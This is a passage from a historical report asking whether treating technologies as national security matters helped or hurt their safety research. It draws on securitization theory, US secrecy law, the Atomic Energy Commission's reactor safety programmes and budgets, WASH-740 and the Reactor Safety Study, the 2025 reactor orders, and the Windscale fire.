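# Did Treating a Technology as National Security Help or Hurt Its Safety Research?

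## What national security control means, and how to judge its effect on safety research

Safety research is the study of how a technology could cause unintended harm and how to prevent it. Examples include working out how a reactor core melts, studying how pathogens escape from laboratories, and trying to detect when an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended. Research that makes a technology more capable is a different activity, although the same people often do both. Most safety research resembles ordinary science, in that researchers publish it, outsiders criticize it, and governments, companies and foundations fund it.

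Sometimes a state decides that a technology bears on its defence or its rivalry with other states, and a military, intelligence or weapons body (a security agency) gets involved. Since 1940 this has happened in one form or another to nuclear reactors, warheads, biological research, cryptography, computer software, spaceflight and the study of earthquakes, and more recently to artificial intelligence. Supporters expect the agency to bring money and seriousness, while critics expect it to impose secrecy and steer the research towards its own worries. Both expectations are plausible, and which of them comes true may depend on what the agency takes over.

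### Safety and security

Ordinary English hardly separates safety from security, and the dictionary definitions collected in *Meaning of Security* explain security partly in terms of safety. In this report, safety concerns harm that nobody intended, while security concerns deliberate harm by an adversary, including theft, sabotage and misuse.

Safety and security can conflict. An engineer worried about fire wants a laboratory door to open with a push from inside, while a guard worried about thieves wants it locked. A bar with an alarm satisfies both, but only if somebody has thought about both risks. The same conflict is harder to resolve for information. A safety engineer wants to publish a design flaw so that everyone who runs the same machine can correct it, while a security officer wants to keep it secret because a saboteur could use it to choose where to strike.

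### Four things that go by one name

"National security control" can mean talk, when officials or experts present a technology mainly as a matter of national defence, perhaps without changing anything else. It can mean funding, when a security agency pays for research that may stay in a university and appear in open journals. It can mean classification, which legally restricts information to people with a clearance and a need to know it. It can also mean direct operational control, when a security agency runs the facilities, employs or commands the people, and decides what to build and when to stop.

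The wartime atomic bomb project had all four of these at once, which is why people tend to run them together, but they arrived separately. Secrecy came first, and physicists started it. Arvin Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, describes how Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, began pressing colleagues in February 1939 to hold back results on nuclear fission. When the government's uranium committee took up the question in April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists impose whatever censorship they felt necessary. That June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a panel that read fission papers before publication and passed the sensitive ones to a limited circle. The Army did not take over the project until 1942. Civilian science administrators also introduced the rule that each worker should know only what his own task required, which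 scientists later blamed on the generals. Quist thinks the administrators adopted it to convince the armed services that academics could keep a secret.

The four separated again after the war. In 1946 Congress moved atomic energy from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, but the same law kept the secrecy. A civilian body can therefore run a closed programme, and a navy can fund an open one. Saying only that a technology "went military" and that its safety research then did well or badly leaves out most of what one would need to know to judge the effect.

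### How talk turns into control

The best-known account of how an issue becomes a security matter is securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to the summary in Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory*, somebody with standing (a minister, an agency, a lobby) declares that something valued, such as the state, faces a threat to its existence, and asks an audience to accept extraordinary measures. This declaration, called a securitizing move, succeeds only if the audience agrees, and often it does not. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) reduce a successful case to three elements: a perceived existential threat, a sense of urgency, and a readiness to bypass established rules.

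In this theory, an issue is securitized when people have been persuaded that it is a security threat, whether or not the threat is real. Wæver nonetheless thought securitization was usually bad because it lets those in power avoid ordinary argument, and he preferred to return issues to normal politics. Later scholars objected that he and his colleagues overemphasized speeches. Baele and Thomson report that fences, shared databases and new specialist offices can turn an issue into a security matter without anyone announcing it. This matters for research because a defence agency can award a grant without anyone making a speech about security.

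Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish between threats and risks. When officials speak of a threat, meaning direct harm from an identifiable enemy, they can justify secrecy and unconstrained action. When they speak of a risk, meaning conditions that could lead to harm, they justify precautions, including safety margins. Safety research fits with talk of risk, but officials can describe the same technology in both ways. In their count of themes in American documents on AI, militarization made up 10.67% of the coded passages in a 2019 report by a national security commission and 1.60% in a 2023 presidential order.

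Security framings also differ in whose survival they treat as at stake. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, observed that states readily see one another as threats, while warnings of threats to everyone have trouble finding an audience. They called framings on this larger scale "macrosecuritization". The political scientist Nathan Sears then asked why states so often fail to act against dangers to all humanity. The abstract of his dissertation, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, covers three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. He answered that two framings compete. In one, the technology endangers humankind, and great powers can agree on restraint. In the other, a rival's possession of it endangers the nation, and fear of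 the rival outweighs fear of the technology.

There are only three cases, and scholars disagree about which count as successes. Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (2023), in his tribute *Nathan Sears*, doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention should count, since the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme ever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has worked, whereas Sears counted nuclear proliferation among the dangers on which the great powers had agreed. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue that the concept of security developed around the sovereign state and its enemies, and that anyone who applies it to humanity may keep old habits, such as letting the strongest decide what protection requires.

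The two framings do not always conflict. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the United States gave up its biological weapons out of self-interest, to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and that the decision lowered the danger for everyone. Still, Sears's argument implies that a security agency that takes charge because of a rival will care more about theft and falling behind than about accidents that would hurt both sides. We can check this prediction against history.

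### How secrecy works in law

American law has two separate systems of secrecy. The ordinary one rests on presidential orders, the first of which Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1940. Under the current order, from 2009, an authorised official may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) lists three levels of classification. Information is Confidential if its release could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage and must set a date for release. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it open, and one who has significant doubt about the level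 must choose the lower one. Readers must have a clearance and a need to know the information.

The order also forbids officials to classify anything in order to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. This gives safety findings real but limited protection, because an official can still classify them in good faith. The order allows officials to classify the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of national security systems, and a safety flaw in a warhead or a submarine is a vulnerability.

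Nuclear information follows a harsher rule. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Congress found that line too difficult to draw, and news of Soviet espionage early in 1946 further discouraged openness. The final Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to produce power. Ordinarily an official has to decide that a document is secret, but the Act made nearly everything about atomic energy secret by law until someone decided to release it. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, calls the same arrangement inside the wartime project "born classified."

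The clause on power put civilian reactors under a rule that Congress had written with bombs in mind. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, the 1954 Act kept all three headings and excluded information that the government had declassified.

It is hard to tell how much this sort of secrecy harms safety. More than forty years after the war, people who knew the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, still disagreed over whether secrecy had nearly caused an accident there. The plant handled solutions of highly enriched uranium, in which a chain reaction can start if too much collects in one place. The chemist Harold Urey told the Senate in 1945 that the staff learned of this danger only because a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory happened to visit. Quist tells this story with a correction he received in 1988. According to the correction, the staff already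 knew of the problem and had designed for it, the visitor asked for a larger safety margin, and later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe. Quist also refers readers to the physicist Richard Feynman's memoir for the opposing view.

Secrecy had benefits too. One of the papers that American physicists withheld in 1940 showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it, and never obtained enough heavy water, the alternative, for key experiments.

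### The historians' quarrel over military money

Money influences research more subtly than secrecy does, and historians of science have argued about its effects for decades. Paul Forman's 1987 article *Behind Quantum Electronics* examined American physics between 1940 and 1960, when the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied most of the federal money for physics in universities. Many physicists were happy with this arrangement because they believed the military was paying for work they would have done anyway. Forman argued that they were fooling themselves, and that the money drew them away from fundamental understanding and towards techniques and devices the services could use, such as the maser and the laser. He thought physicists did not notice how far their sense of what was interesting had shifted, because the grants were generous and few officers gave orders.

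Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 in *Cold War and Hot Physics* that the military could have diverted physics only if physics had a true course to stray from. He saw no such course, because physics is what the physicists of a given time do, and their circumstances always shape it. The military also paid for plenty of work unrelated to weapons, and physicists had helped to build the system that supported them.

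This is a good reply to the charge of distortion. It is weaker against the more modest claim that a different patron would have funded a different mix of research, because that claim requires only a comparison, not an ideal physics. Naomi Oreskes took up that claim in *Science on a Mission* (2021), a history of American oceanography under Navy patronage. She acknowledges that Navy money helped oceanographers learn an enormous amount about deep currents and the sea floor. But the Navy cared about submarines and how sound travels through water, so the ocean as a habitat got much less attention, and secrecy over sea-floor data slowed open scientific debate. Some of the scientists objected at the time. Their complaints are a partial answer to Kevles, because they let us judge the Navy's influence by what these scientists wanted to study and could not, without relying on any notion of pure science.

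Kevles's objection is even weaker when applied to safety research. Physics has no agreed goal, but safety research exists to make accidents rarer and less harmful, so one can at least ask whether it did.

### Three questions, and why they resist an answer

To judge how a security agency affected safety research in a given case, one can ask whether its control raised or cut funding, opened or closed the work to outside scrutiny, and kept or changed research priorities. Control may be good for the research in one of these respects and bad in another. A laboratory may triple its safety budget but lose every independent reviewer. Or it may keep both its budget and reviewers but spend the money on preventing sabotage when an equipment failure, such as a stuck valve, is the more likely danger.

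Funding is the most misleading measure of a sponsor's effect on safety research, though it looks like the easiest to use. Accidents raise safety budgets whoever is in charge, so an agency that takes over shortly before a disaster will seem generous. Budgets also follow general politics. American research spending of almost every kind climbed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and fell from the late 1960s, so we can learn little about a sponsor from a safety programme whose budget followed the same pattern. Security agencies are also drawn to technologies that are already dangerous, which would have attracted some safety money anyway.

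The effects on scrutiny and priorities are hard to judge for a different reason. Secrecy keeps outsiders from reviewing the work, and it also hides the evidence needed to judge these effects. A classified programme may have done excellent safety work that nobody outside can see, or it may have hidden its failures. Historians mostly know about the programmes whose files governments have opened, and there is no reason to think these are typical.

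Judging the effect also requires estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened to the safety research without the security agency. Since no one can observe this, we have to rely on indirect evidence: the same technology before and after a change of control, a civilian and a military programme running side by side, or a proposal that researchers made and the agency turned down. Each kind of evidence has a weakness. For example, governments do not transfer programmes at random, and a navy's reactor does a different job from a power company's.

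Applying any answer to AI also requires comparing AI with the earlier technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz reports the common objection that the two technologies are too different, since a bomb is one kind of weapon and AI has uses across the economy. Hatz replies that a difference can make the comparison useful, for instance by showing that a policy that worked for uranium depended on something software lacks. That seems right if one knows why the policy worked, but the reviewed works disagree even about the effects of secrecy. Some credit Szilard's campaign with making physicists more alert to the uses of their research, while others point out that Soviet spies got through the security at Los Alamos anyway.

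## Civilian reactors in the United States: safety research under the Atomic Energy Commission

Nuclear power is a natural first case because, in the United States, it developed inside the agency that made nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the Army in January 1947 and lasted until January 1975. Under the 1946 Act, its main work was to produce uranium and plutonium for weapons and to develop and test the weapons. The commissioners were civilians, but Mazuzan and Walker (1984) note in *Controlling the Atom* that Congress also created a Military Liaison Committee that could reach the president through the civilian heads of the armed services. A new Act in 1954 also required the AEC to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to protect the public from the stations' hazards.

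The Cold War did more than any shortage of electricity to drive the rush to build civilian reactors. Walker and Wellock (2010) write in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that officials feared above all that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop nuclear power first. In 1953, Commissioner Thomas Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy would move closer to Moscow if the Soviets won it. By the mid-1960s, commercial interest had replaced diplomacy as the main motive. Utilities ordered 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967, many four or five times the size of any then running.

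The AEC's regulatory staff judged each licence application, with advice from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. Neither group had money for experiments. The research budget belonged to the division that developed new reactors.

### What emergency cooling is for

In an ordinary American power reactor, water flows past thin metal tubes full of uranium fuel and carries away the heat. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive material already in the fuel keeps giving off heat as it decays, so the fuel still needs water after shutdown. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the highly pressurized water bursts out as steam. Emergency core cooling is a set of pumps, tanks and sprays that force new water in before the fuel melts. The tubes can fail before the fuel melts because hot steam reacts with the zirconium they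 are made of, making it brittle and releasing hydrogen. If the tubes shatter, the core may collapse into a heap that water cannot get through.

Until 1966, reactor experts thought a failure of emergency cooling would be tolerable because the containment building would hold in the radioactive material. The new reactors were too big for that to be a safe assumption. A task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported in 1967 that a melted core might breach containment, and safety came to depend on emergency cooling, though there was little evidence that it would work. As Physics Today explained in 1973, engineers had to predict what would happen in a particular design without wrecking a full-size reactor.

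The AEC planned the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor at its Idaho testing station in which engineers would break a pipe on purpose. J. Samuel Walker, a historian employed by the AEC's successor but free to reach his own conclusions, gives the most detailed account in *Containing the Atom* (1992). According to Walker, the AEC first meant LOFT to show how an accident unfolds without emergency cooling water. In 1967 it changed the plan to test whether emergency cooling worked. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, would begin with small models containing electric heaters and expected to reach tests with a nuclear core in 1971.

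### Milton Shaw and the delays to LOFT

Milton Shaw ran the division that paid for LOFT. He had come from the Navy's reactor programme. *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, written by a former Los Alamos employee in Physics Today, describes him as a protégé of the programme's head, Admiral Hyman Rickover. Shaw stopped work on LOFT when it was about a tenth complete to impose strict quality rules in the Navy manner. *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of its site, records the resentment this caused among scientists there, who asked why standards that protected a submarine's crew should apply to a short experiment in a desert. Some manufacturers found the rules so demanding that they refused to bid for one of the pumps.

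Shaw had reasons for the rules. If a cheap valve failed during a test, nobody could tell whether the emergency cooling or the valve was at fault. He also wanted to learn what standards commercial plants should meet, since a plant needed about 5,000 engineering standards and professional bodies had written only about 100 specifically for reactors. Phillips also managed the project badly, and the change of purpose in 1967 would have delayed it under any management. But the rules added to these problems, and by early 1970 the AEC did not expect nuclear tests before late 1974.

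Money was also short. President Johnson, who was paying for the Vietnam war and new social programmes, ordered agencies to cut their spending in 1967. The budget office then asked the AEC why safety research should grow when the AEC was licensing reactors that it had judged safe. The AEC replied that it was licensing only their construction, and that it had to settle many safety questions before the plants could run. This was a good answer, but the AEC still got only a roughly level budget.

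Shaw had to divide this budget between existing reactors and the breeder, which he and the commissioners badly wanted. More than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. A breeder surrounds its core with this material, which absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, so the reactor makes more fuel than it burns. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, expected breeders to supply almost unlimited energy. But many designs were cooled with liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

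Spending on the safety of ordinary light-water reactors fell from over $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Breeder safety research received $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 and $7 million in 1970. Together, light-water and breeder spending in 1970 came to roughly the old $30 million. The comparison is loose because it leaves out whatever breeders had received earlier, but it suggests that much of the decline came from the AEC moving safety money from reactors that companies were already building to breeders, few of which existed.

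The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards complained in *Reactor Safety Research* (1969), a letter to Seaborg, that the AEC had slowed, ended or never begun many safety projects. The committee had repeatedly asked for research on what happens when a core melts, and had got very little. A majority thought that the LOFT project should not go ahead if it prevented other urgent safety work. Some experts doubted that results from so small a reactor would settle any decision about a large one.

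Manufacturers wanted even less research. They argued that their designs were already safe and that the AEC should pay to resolve any doubts it had.

### Semiscale and the cooling hearings

In November and December 1970 the Idaho researchers ran four of the preliminary experiments, known as Semiscale. They heated a model core electrically, let the water escape through a break, and injected emergency cooling water. About 90% of the emergency water never reached the core. Steam pressure in the vessel held it back, and it ran out through the same break.

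Semiscale was a poor copy of a power reactor. Its core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a commercial reactor, and it had one cooling loop instead of two to four. Water that missed the core in Semiscale might have reached it in a full-size reactor. But the engineers' computer programs had not predicted that the water would miss the core, and those programs were the main evidence that emergency cooling systems in commercial plants would work. Around the same time, Oak Ridge found that fuel tubes could become brittle after 35 minutes at 1,950°F (about 1,070°C). Manufacturers had claimed that the tubes were safe up to 2,700°F.

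Stephen Hanauer, who led the AEC's review of the problem, learned that the laboratory had already dismantled the Semiscale model to build a better one and that there was no money to reassemble it. Eight of the twelve researchers on related work were about to lose their jobs. None of this was legally secret, but the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, its overseer in Congress. Two committee members heard about the results while visiting Idaho, and the *Washington Post* published the story in May 1971.

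The AEC issued interim rules in June, before Hanauer's group had finished its work. They required that fuel tubes stay below 2,300°F in an accident and that designers assume any emergency water injected while the reactor was still emptying would be lost. Some plants had to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics based in Massachusetts, called the rules vague and the temperature limit too high. Some AEC scientists privately shared these doubts.

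Licensing boards began to hesitate, so the AEC held one national hearing, which opened in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974), who worked for the critics, list the parties as the regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The members of the hearing board were AEC employees, but the critics could question the AEC's experts under oath. Over 135 days and more than 22,000 pages of transcript, the testimony revealed how far those experts disagreed with one another. The hearing probably opened the AEC's safety research to outsiders more thoroughly than anything else in the agency's history.

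The final rule of December 1973 was only moderately stricter, with a limit of 2,200°F. The institutional changes were larger. In May 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, the new chairman, moved safety research from Shaw to a separate division, and Shaw left soon afterwards. In 1974 Congress split the AEC, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The critics did not get everything they wanted. Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) summarizes a federal court decision upholding the AEC's refusal to shut down or restrict twenty plants because of the interim rules.

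LOFT ran its first nuclear loss-of-coolant test in December 1978, about seven years after Phillips's original date. The emergency water reached the core, and the fuel stayed cooler than the computer programs had predicted. The commercial designs were probably better than critics had feared, but nobody could have known that in 1971.

### The safety budget from 1965 to 1986

The new regulator spent far more on research than the AEC had. The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development* puts the regulator's research budget at $52 million in 1975 and $209 million in 1981, with $108 million planned for 1986. Much of the growth was inflation. The same source lists the spending of the utilities' own research institute in both current and 1985 dollars. The institute's $15.0 million in 1975 was worth $28.4 million in 1985 dollars, so the conversion factor for 1975 is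 1.89. The factor for 1981 is 1.22. For earlier years, the conversion below first uses the consumer price index, which rose about 71% between 1965 and 1975.

| Period | Programme | Dollars of the time, per year | 1985 dollars, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | AEC, light-water reactors | over $30 million | about $97 million |
| 1968–71 | AEC, light-water reactors | about $23 million | about $62 million |
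| 1975 | NRC, all research | $52 million | about $98 million |
| 1981 | NRC, all research | $209 million | about $255 million |
| 1986 | NRC, all research | $108 million | about $106 million |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the NRC's figures include some work on advanced reactors and waste. Still, the AEC cut light-water research by more than a third after inflation, compared with less than a quarter in ordinary dollars. The apparent jump in 1975 only returned spending to about its level ten years earlier. In 1986 the NRC's programme was hardly larger than in its first year.

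The dispute over emergency cooling explains the recovery to $52 million in fiscal 1975 better than the split of the AEC does. That fiscal year began in July 1974, six months before the NRC opened, so the recovery was under way while the AEC still existed. Two things could explain the growth from then to 1981. LOFT, which the NRC had inherited, was becoming very expensive, and in March 1979 the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Idaho, where LOFT stood, received about 40% of the research money in both 1975 and 1981, so a good part of the growth probably came from the existing commitment to LOFT and would have happened without the accident.

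The effect of Three Mile Island is clearer in the subjects of research than in the total budget. The NRC moved away from large pipe breaks and towards complicated accidents, melted cores and the behaviour of containment. Research on risk assessment doubled between 1981 and 1986 while the total budget halved. Neither the accident nor the regulator's independence prevented that cut. The National Academies' *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research* found that the NRC had fewer and fewer senior research staff with research experience. It also found almost no work on human error, although operators' mistakes had turned a stuck valve at Three Mile Island into a disaster.

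### WASH-740 and its unpublished update

The AEC also had to say how bad an accident could be, and it was least open about this. In 1957 Congress was considering the Price–Anderson Act, under which the government would cover part of the damage from a nuclear accident, and asked for an estimate of that damage. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory produced a study known as WASH-740. In the worst case they considered, an accident at a fairly small reactor would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage. They thought this extremely unlikely but could only guess at the odds, which they put between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each year a reactor ran.

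In 1964 Chet Holifield of the Joint Committee casually asked for an update, and the AEC agreed. The same Brookhaven laboratory assumed a much larger reactor and failed safety systems, and got much worse results. One estimate was 45,000 deaths, and contamination might cover an area the size of Pennsylvania.

The AEC hoped that a low probability would make these figures less alarming, and hired Planning Research Corporation to calculate one. From about 1,500 reactor-years of experience, the firm concluded with 95% confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. If there had been no catastrophe in those years, the bound follows from simple arithmetic. With a yearly chance of one in 500, the probability of getting through 1,500 years without a catastrophe is (1 − 1/500)^1,500, or about 5%, and with any higher chance it would be lower still. The one in 500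 is therefore a ceiling that reflects how little experience there was, and the firm believed the true figure was smaller. But the AEC could hardly reassure anyone with it. A second method, which relied partly on judgment, gave odds so low that the regulatory staff considered them useless.

If the AEC published the update, opponents of nuclear power, including the coal industry, would quote the 45,000 deaths. If it assumed that safety systems worked, the damage would look too small to justify government insurance. An industry committee advised sending a short letter. Commissioner John Palfrey at first wanted to publish. He pointed out to his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough for the public to bear while companies refused to bear it. He lost the argument and later went along. In June 1965 Seaborg told Congress in two pages that the consequences could be "substantially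 more" than estimated in 1957, but gave no numbers. When an activist asked for the study, Palfrey replied that no new report existed or was planned.

The AEC never classified the update. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, writes that it was "not secret", only unreleased. Officials kept it from the public by leaving it unfinished and then stating, accurately, that it was unfinished. Walker does not think scientists lost much, since the update contained no important new methods. The public lost more, because it was deciding whether to accept the plants. The lack of classification mattered in 1973, when a lawyer for opponents of nuclear power threatened to sue and the AEC concluded that it had to release the drafts. Had they been classified, a court would have been much less likely to help him get them.

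### Fault trees and the Reactor Safety Study

A method from the missile programme made the missing probabilities easier to calculate. In 1962 Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree to find out how American ballistic missile systems might fail. An analyst starts with the unwanted event and works backwards through its possible causes.

In 1963 Bell illustrated the idea with a household water heater. In a simplified version, the tank bursts only if the water overheats and the relief valve sticks, and the water overheats if either the thermostat or its wiring fails. Suppose the thermostat and the wiring each have a one in 100 chance of failing in a given year, and the valve has a one in 1,000 chance of sticking. Because either failure is enough to overheat the water, the analyst adds their chances and gets about one in 50. The tank bursts only if the valve sticks as well, so the analyst multiplies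 that result by the valve's chance and gets one in 50,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If limescale jams both the thermostat and the valve, the chance of a burst is closer to the chance of bad limescale, which may be quite high. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it happened in reactors too. In West Germany, a manufacturing defect had disabled the relays that should have shut down a reactor. General Electric nevertheless put the odds of a certain kind of shutdown failure at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure that Hanauer called "nonsense". Outside experts thought the odds were more likely between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

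In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to attempt the calculation for a whole power station. His team combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts from a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. The team used fault trees to estimate the probability of each branch. The result was the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400.

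The AEC's leaders wanted Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study largely for public relations, and the general manager hoped it would bury WASH-740. James Ramey, the commissioner closest to the industry, resisted any estimate of deaths. "If it shows just one human life, I'm against it," he told a meeting in 1973, according to Wellock. He gave way after Rasmussen roughly estimated the chance of a serious accident at one in a million a year.

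After detailed analysis, the team's draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core-damaging accident at about one in 17,000 per reactor-year. For 1,000 reactors, that means one accident about every 17 years instead of one every 1,000 years. Small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed most of the risk, more than the large pipe break that had dominated the AEC's research. Critics attacked the study for its poor data and for comparing its uncertain figures with well-measured risks such as plane crashes. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a small valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators sharply reduced the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted.

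Even if Shaw had fully funded LOFT, it would have spent the early 1970s testing large pipe breaks. The accident showed that the bigger gaps were in research on melted cores, which the Advisory Committee kept asking the AEC to study, and on ordinary small failures.

### Was national security to blame?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that it had nothing to do with national security. The AEC hid the 1965 update to protect an industry. It cut light-water research because the budget was tight and because it favoured breeder reactors for generating electricity. Manufacturers, who had no military motive, wanted less safety research than the AEC did. The NRC, which neither made weapons nor promoted nuclear power, lost half its research budget within five years.

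This objection is mostly right about the immediate causes. No general ordered Shaw to cut the research, and no secrecy law hid the Semiscale results. The legal category of Restricted Data, which had covered nuclear power since 1946, mattered much less to civilian safety after the 1954 Act opened the technology to companies.

Congress made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power because, as a weapons agency, it already had the laboratories and the expertise. Rivalry with the Soviet Union added urgency in the 1950s, and the cost of the Vietnam War helped to squeeze the budget in the 1960s. Walker and Wellock conclude that the AEC put its military and promotional duties ahead of regulation, and that this gradually destroyed trust in its safety work. National security therefore had a real but indirect effect on safety research, through the agency it had created. The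 missile programme also gave civilian safety research a valuable tool, the fault tree.

Safety research would not obviously have gone better without the AEC, because it would have depended more on manufacturers who thought it unnecessary. A separate civilian regulator with its own research budget from 1954 might have done more. The recovery in safety research after Shaw lost control of its funding is some evidence for that, but public anger over emergency cooling arrived at the same time, and the two effects are hard to separate.

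### National security and the reactor orders of 2025

Part of the old arrangement returned in 2025. On 23 May President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security*, directs the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by the end of September 2028. It also covers reactors at Department of Energy sites, including some that would power data centres for artificial intelligence. Another has the Department of Energy approve test reactors outside its own laboratories, with a target of three achieving a chain reaction by 4 July 2026. The department chose eleven projects in August 2025. The reactors under both orders do not need an NRC licence, because the Atomic Energy Act lets the defence and energy departments approve many of their own.

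If the defence or energy department has already tested a design, a third order bars the NRC from revisiting the risks that the department addressed. A judgment that either department makes under its own authority can therefore carry over into commercial licensing. The order also requires the NRC to reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the legal minimum.

Supporters fairly argue that the NRC is slow and that small test reactors contain far less radioactive material than a power station. But scrutiny is weak, because the Department of Energy is once again both promoting reactors and judging their safety, and its approvals involve nothing like the public hearings of 1972. In January 2026 National Public Radio reported that the Department had rewritten its internal safety orders, cutting hundreds of pages, and shared the new versions with the companies before publishing them.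 The Department answered that removing unnecessary rules would not endanger safety. There is still too little operating experience to settle the matter, since a reactor that started on the July 2026 target would have run for only five months by December.

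## Reactor accidents kept secret in Britain and the Soviet Union

In 1965 the AEC kept a study of a hypothetical accident from the public, but the British and Soviet governments held back facts about real accidents, including facts that engineers at other plants could have used. Two of these accidents happened within two weeks of each other in the autumn of 1957, as Davies (2017) notes in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. They were a fire at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, and an explosion near Kyshtym in the Urals, both at plants that made material for nuclear weapons. The third, at Chernobyl in 1986, destroyed a civilian power reactor, but the ministry behind its design also built the Soviet Union's bombs.

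### The Windscale fire

Windscale's two reactors, known as piles, made the plutonium for Britain's first atomic bomb. Each was a huge stack of graphite with channels that held metal-clad cartridges of uranium. Fans blew air through the channels to remove the heat. The planned output of the two piles together was 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Graphite slows neutrons down, which keeps the chain reaction going, but the neutrons also knock its carbon atoms out of position. The displaced atoms store energy, called Wigner energy after the physicist Eugene Wigner, who had warned the British about it. If the graphite gets warm enough, the atoms drop back into place and release the energy as heat. To prevent an unexpected release, the staff heated each pile from time to time to let the energy out gradually.

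On 7 October 1957, staff at Windscale heated the pile to release energy stored in its graphite. Parts of the pile were unaffected, so they heated it again. According to *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation* (Batten, 2011), the temperature then rose faster than they expected, a cartridge burst, and the uranium inside caught fire in the cooling air. The staff discovered the fire on 10 October and put it out the next day by pumping in water and shutting off the air. Radioactive iodine had drifted over nearby farms, and the authorities stopped sales of their milk.

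The weapons programme had made the piles harder to run. Windscale's designers had planned only for plutonium, but a hydrogen bomb also needed tritium, so the staff loaded other kinds of cartridge to make it. Sun, an engineer at the site (now called Sellafield), blames the tritium work for sudden temperature rises inside the piles. Sun gives little evidence for this, but reports that the official inquiry accepted that such cartridges had helped the fire spread.

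Sir William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's bomb, chaired the inquiry. His committee interviewed 37 people in nine days and delivered its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* on 26 October to the chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site. Penney concluded that the staff had applied the second heating too soon and too fast, but he praised how they dealt with the fire once they found it.

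The Authority advised the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, to publish the report, but he refused. The United States had ended its wartime atomic partnership with Britain in 1946, and he was close to restoring it. Lorna Arnold, the official historian of Britain's nuclear programme, told Barnaby (1998), in *No stranger to fall-out*, that Macmillan had marked every page of his copy in red. She thought he feared giving ammunition to Americans who opposed cooperation. Sun quotes Macmillan's diary entry that publication "might put in jeopardy our chance of getting Congress to agree". Congress had to amend the Atomic Energy Act before the partnership could be restored. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American record of talks between Macmillan and President Eisenhower, shows the US Secretary of State still explaining the remaining steps. The two countries signed their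 agreement in July 1958.

Macmillan may also have wanted to protect public confidence in the nuclear industry. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988) summarises a news report that he ordered the rewriting after warnings about such confidence. When he presented the accident to the Commons, a Labour member, Alfred Robens, reminded him how valuable exports of atomic power stations were. Macmillan replied that Windscale was a military installation with no connection to the civil stations (Hansard, 1957). Either motive would have led to the same decision, so the decision doesn't show which one he acted on. His diary is better evidence, because he gives the American reason there in private.

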